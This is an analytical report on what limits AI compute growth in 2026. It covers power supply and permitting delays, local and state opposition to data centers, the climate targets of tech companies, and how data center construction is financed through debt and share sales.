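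Developers also pay for grid infrastructure. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would fund grid upgrades or its own power supply at its Stargate sites so that the sites don't raise local electricity bills, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026). Ontiveros and colleagues report that utilities increasingly ask developers for large deposits or a promise to pay for power even if they don't use it, and that utilities often owe nothing if they connect a site late.

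Spending more does not remove every delay. Lenders want a customer and a credible schedule before they finance an on-site plant, but a developer needs money for equipment deposits to offer such a schedule. Pandey and colleagues found that the largest turbine makers were taking orders for 2028 and 2029, and that smaller turbines took one to three years to arrive. Some projects fail, and buyers have begun to resell their turbine orders.

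Air pollution permits can take a year or more even in the fastest states. xAI built the power plant for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, which let it run turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging this arrangement in federal court. Permit delays led the developers of two other sites, Oracle's Project Jupiter and a Nebius data center in New Jersey, to switch to fuel cells, which pollute less than gas engines but cost about twice as much for the same capacity.

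## Have worries about waste and local opposition stopped data centers?

Local opposition has blocked or delayed data centers worth well over $100 billion in the United States in 2026, though much of that building may go ahead later or somewhere else. Concern about the electricity, water and pollution behind AI could also lead developers to train less, but no developer is publicly known to have shrunk or cancelled a frontier training run on environmental grounds.

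### Early warnings about the energy used in training

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum made the first widely quoted estimate of the carbon emissions from developing a language model. They calculated that an automated search for the best model design, which trains many candidates, emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel.

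The estimate was much too high. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, which had run the search, put the true figure at about 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Strubell and colleagues had assumed less efficient hardware and had not realized that the search tested small stand-in models.

*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge, Smith and Etzioni, 2019) criticized researchers' incentives. It used "Red AI" to mean work that gets better results mainly by using more compute, and proposed that every paper report its FLOP alongside its accuracy so that reviewers could reward efficiency. Leading developers now disclose less about the compute behind their models than they did in 2020.

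Environmental concerns can change where a model is trained more easily than whether it is trained. BLOOM, an open model that an international group of researchers trained in France in 2022, was about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat estimated that training BLOOM used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Patterson and colleagues estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours and 552 tonnes for GPT-3. BLOOM used a third of the electricity but emitted 22 times less carbon dioxide, mainly because France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

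Even a developer that charged itself for all the climate damage from a run would have little reason to shrink the run. If the 0.31 terawatt-hours used to train Grok 4 came entirely from fossil fuels, at half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the run emitted about 155,000 tonnes. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the damage from one tonne at about $190, so the charge for the run would be about $29 million. That is slightly more than the electricity cost and about 6 percent of the run's probable amortized cost. In the simple model with b = 0.5, such a charge would cut compute by about 11 percent and delay a run of a given size by less than a month.

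Ethereum's developers did give up mining partly to save energy, but their network could do its job without the computing.

### Climate targets and rising emissions

Large technology companies set climate targets before the AI boom. In January 2020 Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits. Google promised in 2020 to run on carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030, and in 2021 it promised to reach net-zero emissions by the same date.

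By 2024 Google's emissions, as it counts them toward its climate goal, were 51 percent above their 2019 level. In Microsoft's 2024 financial year, its emissions were 23 percent above their 2020 level and its energy use was 168 percent above. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had called the company's 2020 climate pledge a moonshot, and in 2024 he said that AI had moved the moon about five times as far away.

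These targets have influenced what kind of power the companies buy. Google's data centers used 27 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, but Google reported that their energy emissions fell 12 percent because new clean power came online. Neither company announced a limit on training in response to its rising emissions. A company can buy more clean power to pursue its climate target, or miss the target, without training a smaller model.

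Our World in Data also concludes that training probably uses less electricity than inference, and estimates that AI as a whole used about 0.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2025. Developers can easily answer general complaints about waste by citing that small share. It is less help with local complaints, because data centers use more than 20 percent of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

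### Pauses in Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

Governments first paused data center construction before generative AI became popular, in places where it was straining a single city's grid or land. Most of the data centers affected served cloud customers, so these cases are better evidence about where data centers go after a pause than about AI training.

| Place | Pause | Terms for building again | Where the building went |
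|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2019 to early 2022 | Pilot for sites of 10 to 30 megawatts with strict efficiency limits; about 80 megawatts awarded in 2023 | Johor in Malaysia, just across the border, and Batam in Indonesia |
| Dublin | From late 2021; the grid operator expected no new connections until about 2028 | Developers must supply power of their own | Sites that already had connections kept growing; some new projects went to other European cities |
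| Amsterdam | July 2019 to mid-2020, with neighboring Haarlemmermeer | Designated areas, efficiency limits and a cap on added power until 2030 | Other Dutch sites, until national limits on the largest ones in 2022 |

Singapore's pause on new data centers displaced the most construction. Johor, in neighboring Malaysia, had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. Three years later, developers had more than a gigawatt running, under construction or planned there. Singapore eventually let operators build again, but on a much smaller scale than in Johor.

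Data centers in Ireland kept growing for years despite Dublin's restrictions, because the restrictions applied to new connections and many companies already had contracts. Data centers' share of the country's electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2023, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. A pause on new approvals therefore affects supply only after developers have used up the ones they already have.

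Opposition stopped one very large project in the Netherlands. Meta planned a data center of about 200 megawatts at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, and dropped it in 2022 after local protests and resistance in parliament. The national government then restricted data centers of that size to two areas in the north. Meta lost the Zeewolde site, but its total compute kept growing quickly.

### Projects blocked or delayed in the United States

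The most complete American count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs that tracks local opposition to data centers. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025. In the second quarter it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reported an estimate of $64 billion in halted investment. "Halted" may not mean the same as "blocked or delayed", so the three quarters do not show a clear trend.

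If no project appears twice, 120 projects worth $198 billion were blocked or delayed in the first two quarters. Announced values do not always include chips, so these projects represent somewhere between 5 gigawatts, at $38 billion per gigawatt with chips, and 15 gigawatts, at roughly a third of that without them. SemiAnalysis forecasts 21 gigawatts of new American demand in 2026 alone. The blocked projects would have opened over several years, so their effect on any one year is smaller than this comparison suggests.

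Combining blocked and delayed projects also overstates the setbacks to developers. The group's first report, which covered about two years to March 2025, found $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. Some of these projects would probably have failed anyway for lack of power, money or a tenant.

Opposition to data centers is large and mostly local. Grist counts more than 800 groups in 49 states that oppose about 1,500 planned data centers. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups, according to Fortune (2026). Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind a proposed $100 billion data center project in Utah, has claimed that national opponents receive Chinese money, but experts cited by Fortune saw little evidence for this and considered the opposition organic.

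### The vote of November 3

The opponents' biggest success came in the November 2026 midterm elections. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

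Gioino (2026) argues in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* that voters mostly set conditions on data centers. In Perry, Ohio, 87 percent voted to make large developers that want tax breaks post financial guarantees and meet noise limits. Grove City required a public vote on any project above 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. But Trapnell lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans, and many of the other measures effectively ban AI data centers. Sunbury, where Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus, voted 79 percent to 21 to ban sites above 25 megawatts, and a site built for frontier training can need forty times that much power.

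At least one project appears to have ended as a direct result of local opposition. Hubbard, Ohio, approved its data center ban by 76 percent to 24, and the mayor has since said a proposed 300-megawatt data center is dead. The developer could still propose it in another town, although Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before the vote.

### State pauses, including Texas

A state ban can push a data center project much farther away than a town ban, which may only move it to the next county. Data Center Watch found moratorium bills in 14 states in early 2026, with sponsors from both parties. The bills varied widely. Georgia's proposed a one-year pause to hear from residents, while Maryland's would have barred data centers until the state required them to sit beside a power plant, according to ENR's *AI Infrastructure*. Maine came closest to an early statewide ban, falling one House vote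 short. Its bill would have paused development until November 2027, according to Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026).

New York went further when its legislature passed a pause on very large data centers and Governor Kathy Hochul then launched the first statewide moratorium on them. According to Reader Supported News' *A Look at the Growing Movement to Stop Data Centers*, supporters argued that the 28 large data centers planned for the state could raise its energy use by about a third and make its climate targets even harder to meet. This is the clearest American case in which a climate argument helped to stop construction. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, sees the moratorium as part of a shift in which governments restrict data centers before anyone proposes one.

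Texas matters far more to AI, because about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is there. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had called the state the epicenter of AI development in 2025, paused new grid connections for data centers in August 2026. In September he told the state's environmental agency not to issue permits to data center projects until they had completed audits of their power and water use. That agency also issues the air permits for on-site gas plants, so developers could not easily avoid the grid pause by generating their own power.

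Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an "immediate moratorium" on new permits. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, reports that the moratorium would last until the legislature passed laws on electricity and water costs, union labor and local consent. The legislature next meets from January to the end of May 2027, so the pause could end within months or continue much longer if lawmakers disagree. Sites that already have permits could continue.

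Estimates of how much planned capacity is at risk are high. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite one estimate that 41 percent of planned American capacity is in states that back a pause, and another that half of proposed additions are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. Both figures cover capacity that could be affected, including projects that will go ahead, and they probably count some projects more than once.

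### Who pays for the extra power

Residents object to noise, water use and pollution, but their most common complaint is higher electricity bills. In a poll that Gioino cites, more than 70 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near them, and rising power prices were the top reason. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution that Black environmental organizers had been voicing for years.

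The industry's defenders agree that rising household bills are a real problem but say critics blame the wrong cause. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors rapid adoption of new technology, argues in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* that if data centers inherently raised bills, similar growth would raise them by similar amounts everywhere, and it does not. In some regions, utilities pay power plants a reservation fee based on forecasts of future demand, so households can pay more before anyone builds a data center. In others, utilities pay only for the electricity that plants deliver, and the same growth has less effect on prices.

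The argument is right about how the charge works, but data centers still raise bills under the present rules. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, uses reservation fees. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of one auction, for 2025 and 2026, to current and expected data center demand. Households in those states are paying more as a result, and better rules could move the cost to the companies. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a joint bill on how data centers' energy costs reach consumers, according to GlobeSt (2026).

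Bills don't fully explain the opposition. Texas has no such reservation fee, yet 57 percent of registered voters polled there in August opposed a data center in their community.

### OpenAI's pledges and its plans for 2027

Two days after the election, OpenAI published what it calls a National Community Compact in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. It promised to pay for the electricity and grid equipment its campuses need, and to post financial guarantees before major spending so that other customers do not pay if a project fails. It also promised to publish its electricity and water use and to stop asking public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Much of this repeated OpenAI's January promise about its Stargate sites, which came days after a similar one from Microsoft, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will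 Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026).

The compact covers only campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, while OpenAI has mostly rented its compute from other companies. Its promises would also cost little compared with delay. Even if they doubled the $590 million yearly electricity bill of a one-gigawatt site, the extra cost would equal only about 20 days of the site's rental revenue.

The election also led OpenAI's executives to discuss on 4 November whether to revise how much compute they expect to have in 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). OpenAI announced no cuts, delays or cancellations. On 6 November its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company would press ahead with its American expansion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm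 sweep* (2026). Friar was raising money at the time, so she had a strong incentive to sound confident.

OpenAI's largest projects in the affected states would add little compute in 2027 anyway. Project Camellia in Georgia is due to receive its 3.2 gigawatts between 2028 and 2032, and the roughly 8-gigawatt campus in Pike County, Ohio, will open in stages until 2032. Most of OpenAI's 2027 compute has to come from sites that already exist or are under construction. The ones in Texas could still be delayed if they need another permit or grid connection. If opposition substantially reduces OpenAI's compute, the effect should appear from 2028.

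### Moved, delayed or never built

Developers have continued to find sites, even while opponents were blocking or delaying projects at a record rate. At about the same time, in the spring of 2026, OpenAI said it had passed its 2029 goal of securing 10 gigawatts of American capacity and had added more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days (Developments Today, *OpenAI is framing compute as the central infrastructure problem*). Secured capacity is mostly contracts and plans, but the figure shows that refusals in some towns did not leave OpenAI without sites.

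Some companies changed their plans after the November vote. Google announced a $17 billion data center in Wyoming, its first in the state, and ByteDance was considering a larger project in Brazil, Reuters reports. But these decisions must have been in preparation before the election. Nvidia is turning toward refitting small existing buildings, according to *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* (Hess, 2026). Small sites suit inference better than the largest training runs. The industry also threatens to move. A lobbyist quoted by E&E News warned that repealing state tax breaks creates uncertainty for investors.

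Moving a data center project gets harder as more places restrict construction. When Singapore paused new data centers, nearby Johor was willing to host them. If Texas, Ohio, Georgia and New York all restrict large sites, a developer would have to find land, power and permits in another state, which may be considering its own pause. A national moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026, would leave only foreign sites.

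If a pause in Texas removed a quarter of the AI compute added in the United States for a year, and none of the work moved, the world would add roughly 18 percent less that year, since the United States gets about 72 percent of new AI compute. At 2.5-fold yearly growth, the delay would be two to three months. If pauses removed half of American additions, it would be about six months. Both estimates are probably too high for 2027, because many sites already have permits and some of the chips meant for blocked sites would go elsewhere.

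Blocking a data center reduces total compute only when chips are plentiful. In 2026, chips were scarce enough that those meant for a blocked site often went to another. That will change if chip production grows faster than the supply of power and buildings.

MacCarthy and Klaus argue that a slowdown in data center construction would help AI developers. If the industry could support 100 new data centers and companies planned 1,000, local opposition might keep them from building some of the excess 900. Slower growth in supply would also make each training run more expensive, so no developer would need to fear a rival pulling far ahead, and all could spend less on training and more on answering customers' queries.

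The contest model supports only part of this, since a higher price for everyone shrinks training runs but not budgets. Developers spend less only if the prize shrinks, and for that MacCarthy and Klaus rely on the claim that existing models are good enough for almost all business uses. They point out that Anthropic's largest model, Fable 5, has leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools. That share understates a large model's value to its developer, which can also distill it into smaller models. Opposition also raises costs less for a developer that already holds permits and grid connections than for one still looking for a site, so pauses could strengthen the largest companies while slowing later entrants.

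## Is money now limiting the data center buildout?

Lenders charged the weakest data center companies far more in the autumn of 2026 than in the summer, and some banks became reluctant to lend to the industry at all. But the strongest companies could still raise record sums, and most announced cutbacks had other causes, usually late construction. A credit squeeze would take a year or more to affect training, because builders have already raised most of the money for the data centers due to open in 2027.

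### How companies pay for data centers

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centers mostly with cash from their existing businesses. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital expenditure at these four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, in the third quarter of the year. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, turned negative that quarter, and its share price fell. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through its financial year ending in June 2027, but plans to seek extra financing when it sees fit, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*.

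Once investment exceeds cash flow, borrowing has to grow much faster than investment. Suppose both investment and cash flow are $700 billion in 2026, and in 2027 investment grows 30 percent while cash flow grows 15 percent. The companies would then have to raise $105 billion, and more if they want to keep paying dividends and replace old debt. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from about $250 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout.

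Some of this borrowing never appears in the big companies' own accounts. A special purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single deal, borrows the money, buys the chips or buildings and rents them to the company that wants them. Meta raised $27 billion for a data center this way, at an interest rate about one percentage point higher than on its own bonds, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Gartner* (2025). Meta was willing to pay the extra interest, about $270 million a year, to keep the debt off its balance sheet.

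AI developers depend on such deals even more, because they have short financial records and large losses. They mostly rent their compute, and other companies borrow against the rent. Whether money limits frontier training therefore depends on whether lenders trust a developer to keep paying rent for years.

### Anthropic's linked debt

Anthropic is the best-documented example. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan, none of it borrowed by Anthropic itself. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and lent $15.2 billion to build five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity.

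A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows the money for the chips. It buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. The racks are the collateral, so lenders can take and sell them if the rent stops. Investors provide the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the borrowing never gets far ahead of deliveries.

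Broadcom, which makes the TPUs with Google, earns more if Anthropic deploys more of them. It therefore agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. The Paypers reports that this guarantee materially reduced the cost of the loans it covers.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Covered by Broadcom | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
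| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

The 8.5 percent rate is higher than the 5.75 percent rate because the B lenders are repaid last and Broadcom doesn't cover their losses. If Anthropic defaulted at the start, when it owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $20 billion, all of that money would go to the A1 and A2 lenders. Broadcom would pay them the other $10 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B lenders would share the last $2 billion, less than half of the $4.5 billion they had lent.

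The gap between the two rates gives a rough idea of how risky lenders thought Anthropic was. If the A2 notes were safe and a default would wipe out the B notes, the two would be equally attractive when:

1.085 × (1 − chance of default in a year) = 1.0575

The implied chance of default is about 2.5 percent a year, or 12 percent over the five-year lease. It would be higher if lenders expect to recover some money from the racks, but lower after allowing for the extra return they want for taking a risk. Few lenders would offer any company $4.5 billion without outside support if they thought it likely to fail.

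The data centers are financed in a similar way. At each of the five sites, a project company borrows the money, builds the data center and rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with this support, the $3.2 billion of debt for bitcoin miner TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site carries 7.75 percent interest. Google's support there starts only when each building's lease does, so lenders bear the risk that TeraWulf finishes late.

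### Why Epoch AI thought finance would not be the limit

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Investors arranged much of Anthropic's debt in early 2026, before its revenue jumped, and some accepted the risk of an Anthropic default with no one else backing the debt. A larger Anthropic should be able to support much larger loans. Lenders should also become more comfortable with new deals as the first ones pay out on schedule.

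The market was growing quickly. Forkast put the debt behind Anthropic's chip leases alone at $71 billion after about 60 days of deals. Broadcom was also discussing another $60 billion to $100 billion for Anthropic and other companies, according to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*. About $30 billion of that, roughly a third, would be junior debt, which is repaid last. Junior debt made up 13 percent of the first deal, so Broadcom and its bankers evidently thought investors were ready to take more risk.

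The argument's weak point is the size of the guarantees. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the first deal's price, this would take about $700 billion of debt. If Broadcom covered the same share, it would guarantee about $600 billion, more than twenty times its free cash flow in its 2025 financial year. Either lenders would have to do without most of that support, or other large companies would have to provide it. The argument therefore depends on lenders' confidence continuing to grow, but their confidence fell in the autumn.

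### What happened to lending in the autumn

The first signs of tighter funding were small. Investors began to ask for a discount on high-yield bonds, which builders with low credit ratings sell at higher interest rates because the risk of default is higher. With a discount, the builder receives less than it promises to repay. Builders had sold about $55 billion of these bonds for AI projects in the year so far. All four high-yield data center deals after July involved a discount, compared with three of the ten before them, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 董静's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*. CleanSpark, a Bitcoin miner building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar with a 7.875 percent interest rate. The discount cost it only about $35 million, but investors wanted to be paid for the risk that the building would be late, even though few lenders doubt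 Meta as a tenant.

In October it also became harder to raise money backed by an AI developer's promises. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reports that lenders asked for high interest rates and extra protection on $5 billion of debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that AI borrowing helped push American corporate bond sales to a record that same month. Lenders were still lending, but they had more requests to choose from.

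CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, suffered most. In June it sold bonds yielding 9.675 percent. By mid-October their price had fallen so far that a buyer would earn about 15 percent a year, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The yield passed 16 percent in early November, according to CNBC, as cited in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026), and insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's. At a 16 percent yield, a bond that pays 9.625 percent until 2032 is worth a little under 80 cents on the dollar.

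A fall in the price of CoreWeave's existing bonds doesn't raise the interest it pays on them, but it does show what return investors would want on new ones. A neocloud constantly needs to issue new bonds because it buys its chips before its customers pay to use them. CoreWeave's debt had grown from $35.6 billion at the end of June to $41.6 billion by the time *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains* (Sirois, 2026) described its results in November. Analysts cited in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) say CoreWeave has alternatives to the bond market, but stock investors had just turned against a Korean company in the same business.

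On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost $2.5 trillion of market value. According to Reuters, some banks that had competed for AI deals a few weeks earlier then told borrowers they would be reluctant to finance more, even with guarantees from Anthropic or Google. Their reluctance is the most direct evidence against Epoch AI's conclusion, because those guarantees made the earlier loans possible. But the evidence is thin, since Reuters relied on unnamed sources, did not name the lenders, and described a change of only a few days.

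The banks are reluctant partly because they avoid lending too much to any one industry, however sound each loan looks. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that debt investors' books "have become full". At JPMorgan Chase, the category of property loans that includes data centers had grown from 8 to 12 percent of commercial real estate lending in three years. A bank that has reached its limit will refuse a good borrower at any interest rate, at least until it sells some loans or starts a new year's budget.

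### How much dearer compute becomes when interest rates rise

When companies can borrow, higher interest rates raise the cost of compute only modestly, because chips have short lives and companies repay the loans quickly. Over a five-year loan, most of each payment covers the chips and only a small part covers interest. The next table shows the yearly payment on $1 billion of chips that a company buys entirely with borrowed money and pays off in five equal installments.

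| Interest rate | Who faced it | Yearly payment | Compared with 5.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.75% | Lenders to Anthropic's chip vehicle, with Broadcom's support | $236 million | – |
| 8.5% | The same vehicle, without support | $254 million | Up 8% |
| 9.675% | CoreWeave in June | $262 million | Up 11% |
| 16% | CoreWeave in November, if it had sold new bonds | $305 million | Up 30% |

CoreWeave's rout would therefore add about 17 percent to the cost of chips it bought with new bonds. A developer that had to pay 17 percent more for all its compute would buy 27 percent less under the simple model with b = 0.5, or 14 percent less on a fixed budget. But most compute belongs to companies that borrow far more cheaply, and customers with long contracts keep paying their old price.

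Higher interest rates affect buildings more than chips, because owners repay building loans over much longer periods. If the rate rises from 7.75 to 9.75 percent, the yearly payment rises by 5 percent on a five-year loan for chips and by 15 percent on a 20-year loan for a building. 董静 describes data center projects that need to earn about 12 percent and face borrowing costs close to that. A small further rise in rates would make such a project not worth building, even if it has a tenant.

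Higher borrowing costs hardly matter to hyperscalers yet. According to Reuters, the extra interest they pay on ten-year bonds, compared with the US government, had risen by about half a percentage point in 2026, versus about a fifth of a point for strong industrial companies outside AI. Half a point on $250 billion of new debt adds $1.25 billion a year in interest, or 0.2 percent of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure.

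Some of the rise in interest rates comes from the AI industry's own borrowing. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said heavy bond sales by technology companies were one reason government bond yields rose. Demand from AI companies also accounted for part of the rise in chip rents earlier in the year.

### Can AI revenue repay the spending?

Lenders are nervous, and the research firm Gartner does not expect the data centers to earn back their cost. *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* (Dina, 2026) reports the firm's October estimate that AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover this spending, its financing costs and a 12 percent return, but Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion. It also expects more than 80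 percent of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030.

Timing explains part of the gap. A data center that opens in 2030 will earn most of its income after 2030, so a calculation that stops in that year includes all of its cost but little of its revenue. Gartner partly allows for this, since it expects the 12 percent return no earlier than the end of 2032 if spending continues on its present path. It still estimates that more than $4 trillion of assets are at risk of a write-down through 2032.

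The forecast of $3.6 trillion looks low compared with recent growth. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $110 billion a year by the autumn of 2026. If their revenue doubled each year from there, they would take in about $3.3 trillion between 2027 and 2030, nearly as much as Gartner expects from the whole industry. Both had been growing faster than that, as OpenAI's revenue had tripled in a year and Anthropic's had grown twelvefold.

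To reach $8.5 trillion, however, the two companies would have to grow about 2.65-fold a year and earn $5.4 trillion in 2030 alone, almost a fifth of today's US economy. Other companies also earn money from AI, so the two would not need to do this by themselves. Even so, the plan pays off on time only if AI takes over a substantial share of paid work within four years. Gartner and the builders disagree mostly about whether that will happen, and interest rates have little to do with their disagreement.

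### Anthropic's offering and its commitments

Shareholders remained much more willing than lenders to provide money in November, when some banks were turning away Anthropic's guarantees. On 17 November, twelve days after the market fell, Anthropic proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for at most about $64 billion, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Two days later, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

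When Anthropic's prospects become more uncertain, lenders have good reason to withdraw even as shareholders stay. A lender who charges 8.5 percent earns no more than that however well Anthropic does, and loses money if it fails. A shareholder loses everything if Anthropic fails but can earn many times the investment if it succeeds. A company that can sell shares therefore has another way to pay for compute when lenders withdraw, but a neocloud whose share price has collapsed does not.

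Anthropic needs the money to pay for what it has already promised to buy. A filing in early November listed $895.4 billion of commitments, of which $213.8 billion was conditional or could be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). A week later the total was $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with some commitments lasting until 2045. Of this total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

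The share sale would cover a little over a year of those payments. After that, Anthropic must pay from revenue, borrow or sell more shares. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure took 58 percent of its revenue. To keep that percentage the same while paying $70.7 billion, Anthropic needs about $122 billion of revenue over the year. Starting from $17 billion a quarter, revenue would reach that total by growing 25 percent every quarter. Revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, so the first year looks manageable if growth slows gradually.

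Anthropic has committed to spend much more on compute than its customers have committed to spend with it. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic has been trying to narrow this gap by offering discounts to customers who commit for several years.

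Some of Anthropic's funding also depends on revenue. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic pays its chip rent with the Broadcom notes, and the 9 percent interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. A dollar of this debt grows to $1.54 in five years. These terms suit a company that expects to be much richer by then, but they are dangerous if it turns out not to be.

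These contracts would delay the effect of a financial shock on training. If revenue disappointed in 2027, Anthropic would still have to pay for its contracted compute, used or not, so it would have little reason to cut training immediately. Instead, it would sign fewer contracts for 2029 and 2030. If it could not pay at all, its landlords and their lenders would be left with chips to rent to someone else.

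### OpenAI's lower target

OpenAI lowered its publicly stated spending goal months before credit tightened. In November 2025 Sam Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending through 2030. Many commentators read this as a cut of more than half.

The two figures cover different periods, which accounts for much of the difference. If OpenAI spent $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years, it would spend $875 billion in the first five, and the new target of $600 billion would be a cut of about a third. But companies expect their spending to grow. If OpenAI's grew 25 percent a year, it would spend about $580 billion in the first five years, and the new target would not be a cut.

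OpenAI's target of spending $600 billion from 2026 through 2030 implies slower growth than in 2026, when it planned to triple its spending to $50 billion. To reach the target, it would have to increase spending by about 45 percent a year after 2026. At that rate, it would spend about $230 billion from 2026 through 2028, close to the $235 billion it had separately projected for training and running its models. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, OpenAI's compute would still roughly double every year, compared with about fourfold growth in 2026.

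According to CNBC, investors had worried that OpenAI's ambitions were too large for its likely revenue, and the new target was more closely tied to the revenue it expected. The reason for the change was therefore expected returns. Nobody suggested that chips or loans had become too expensive, and neither chip prices nor borrowing costs had risen much yet. Over the following months, OpenAI still signed contracts for American capacity faster than it had planned.

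### Dearer money, weaker revenue or late construction

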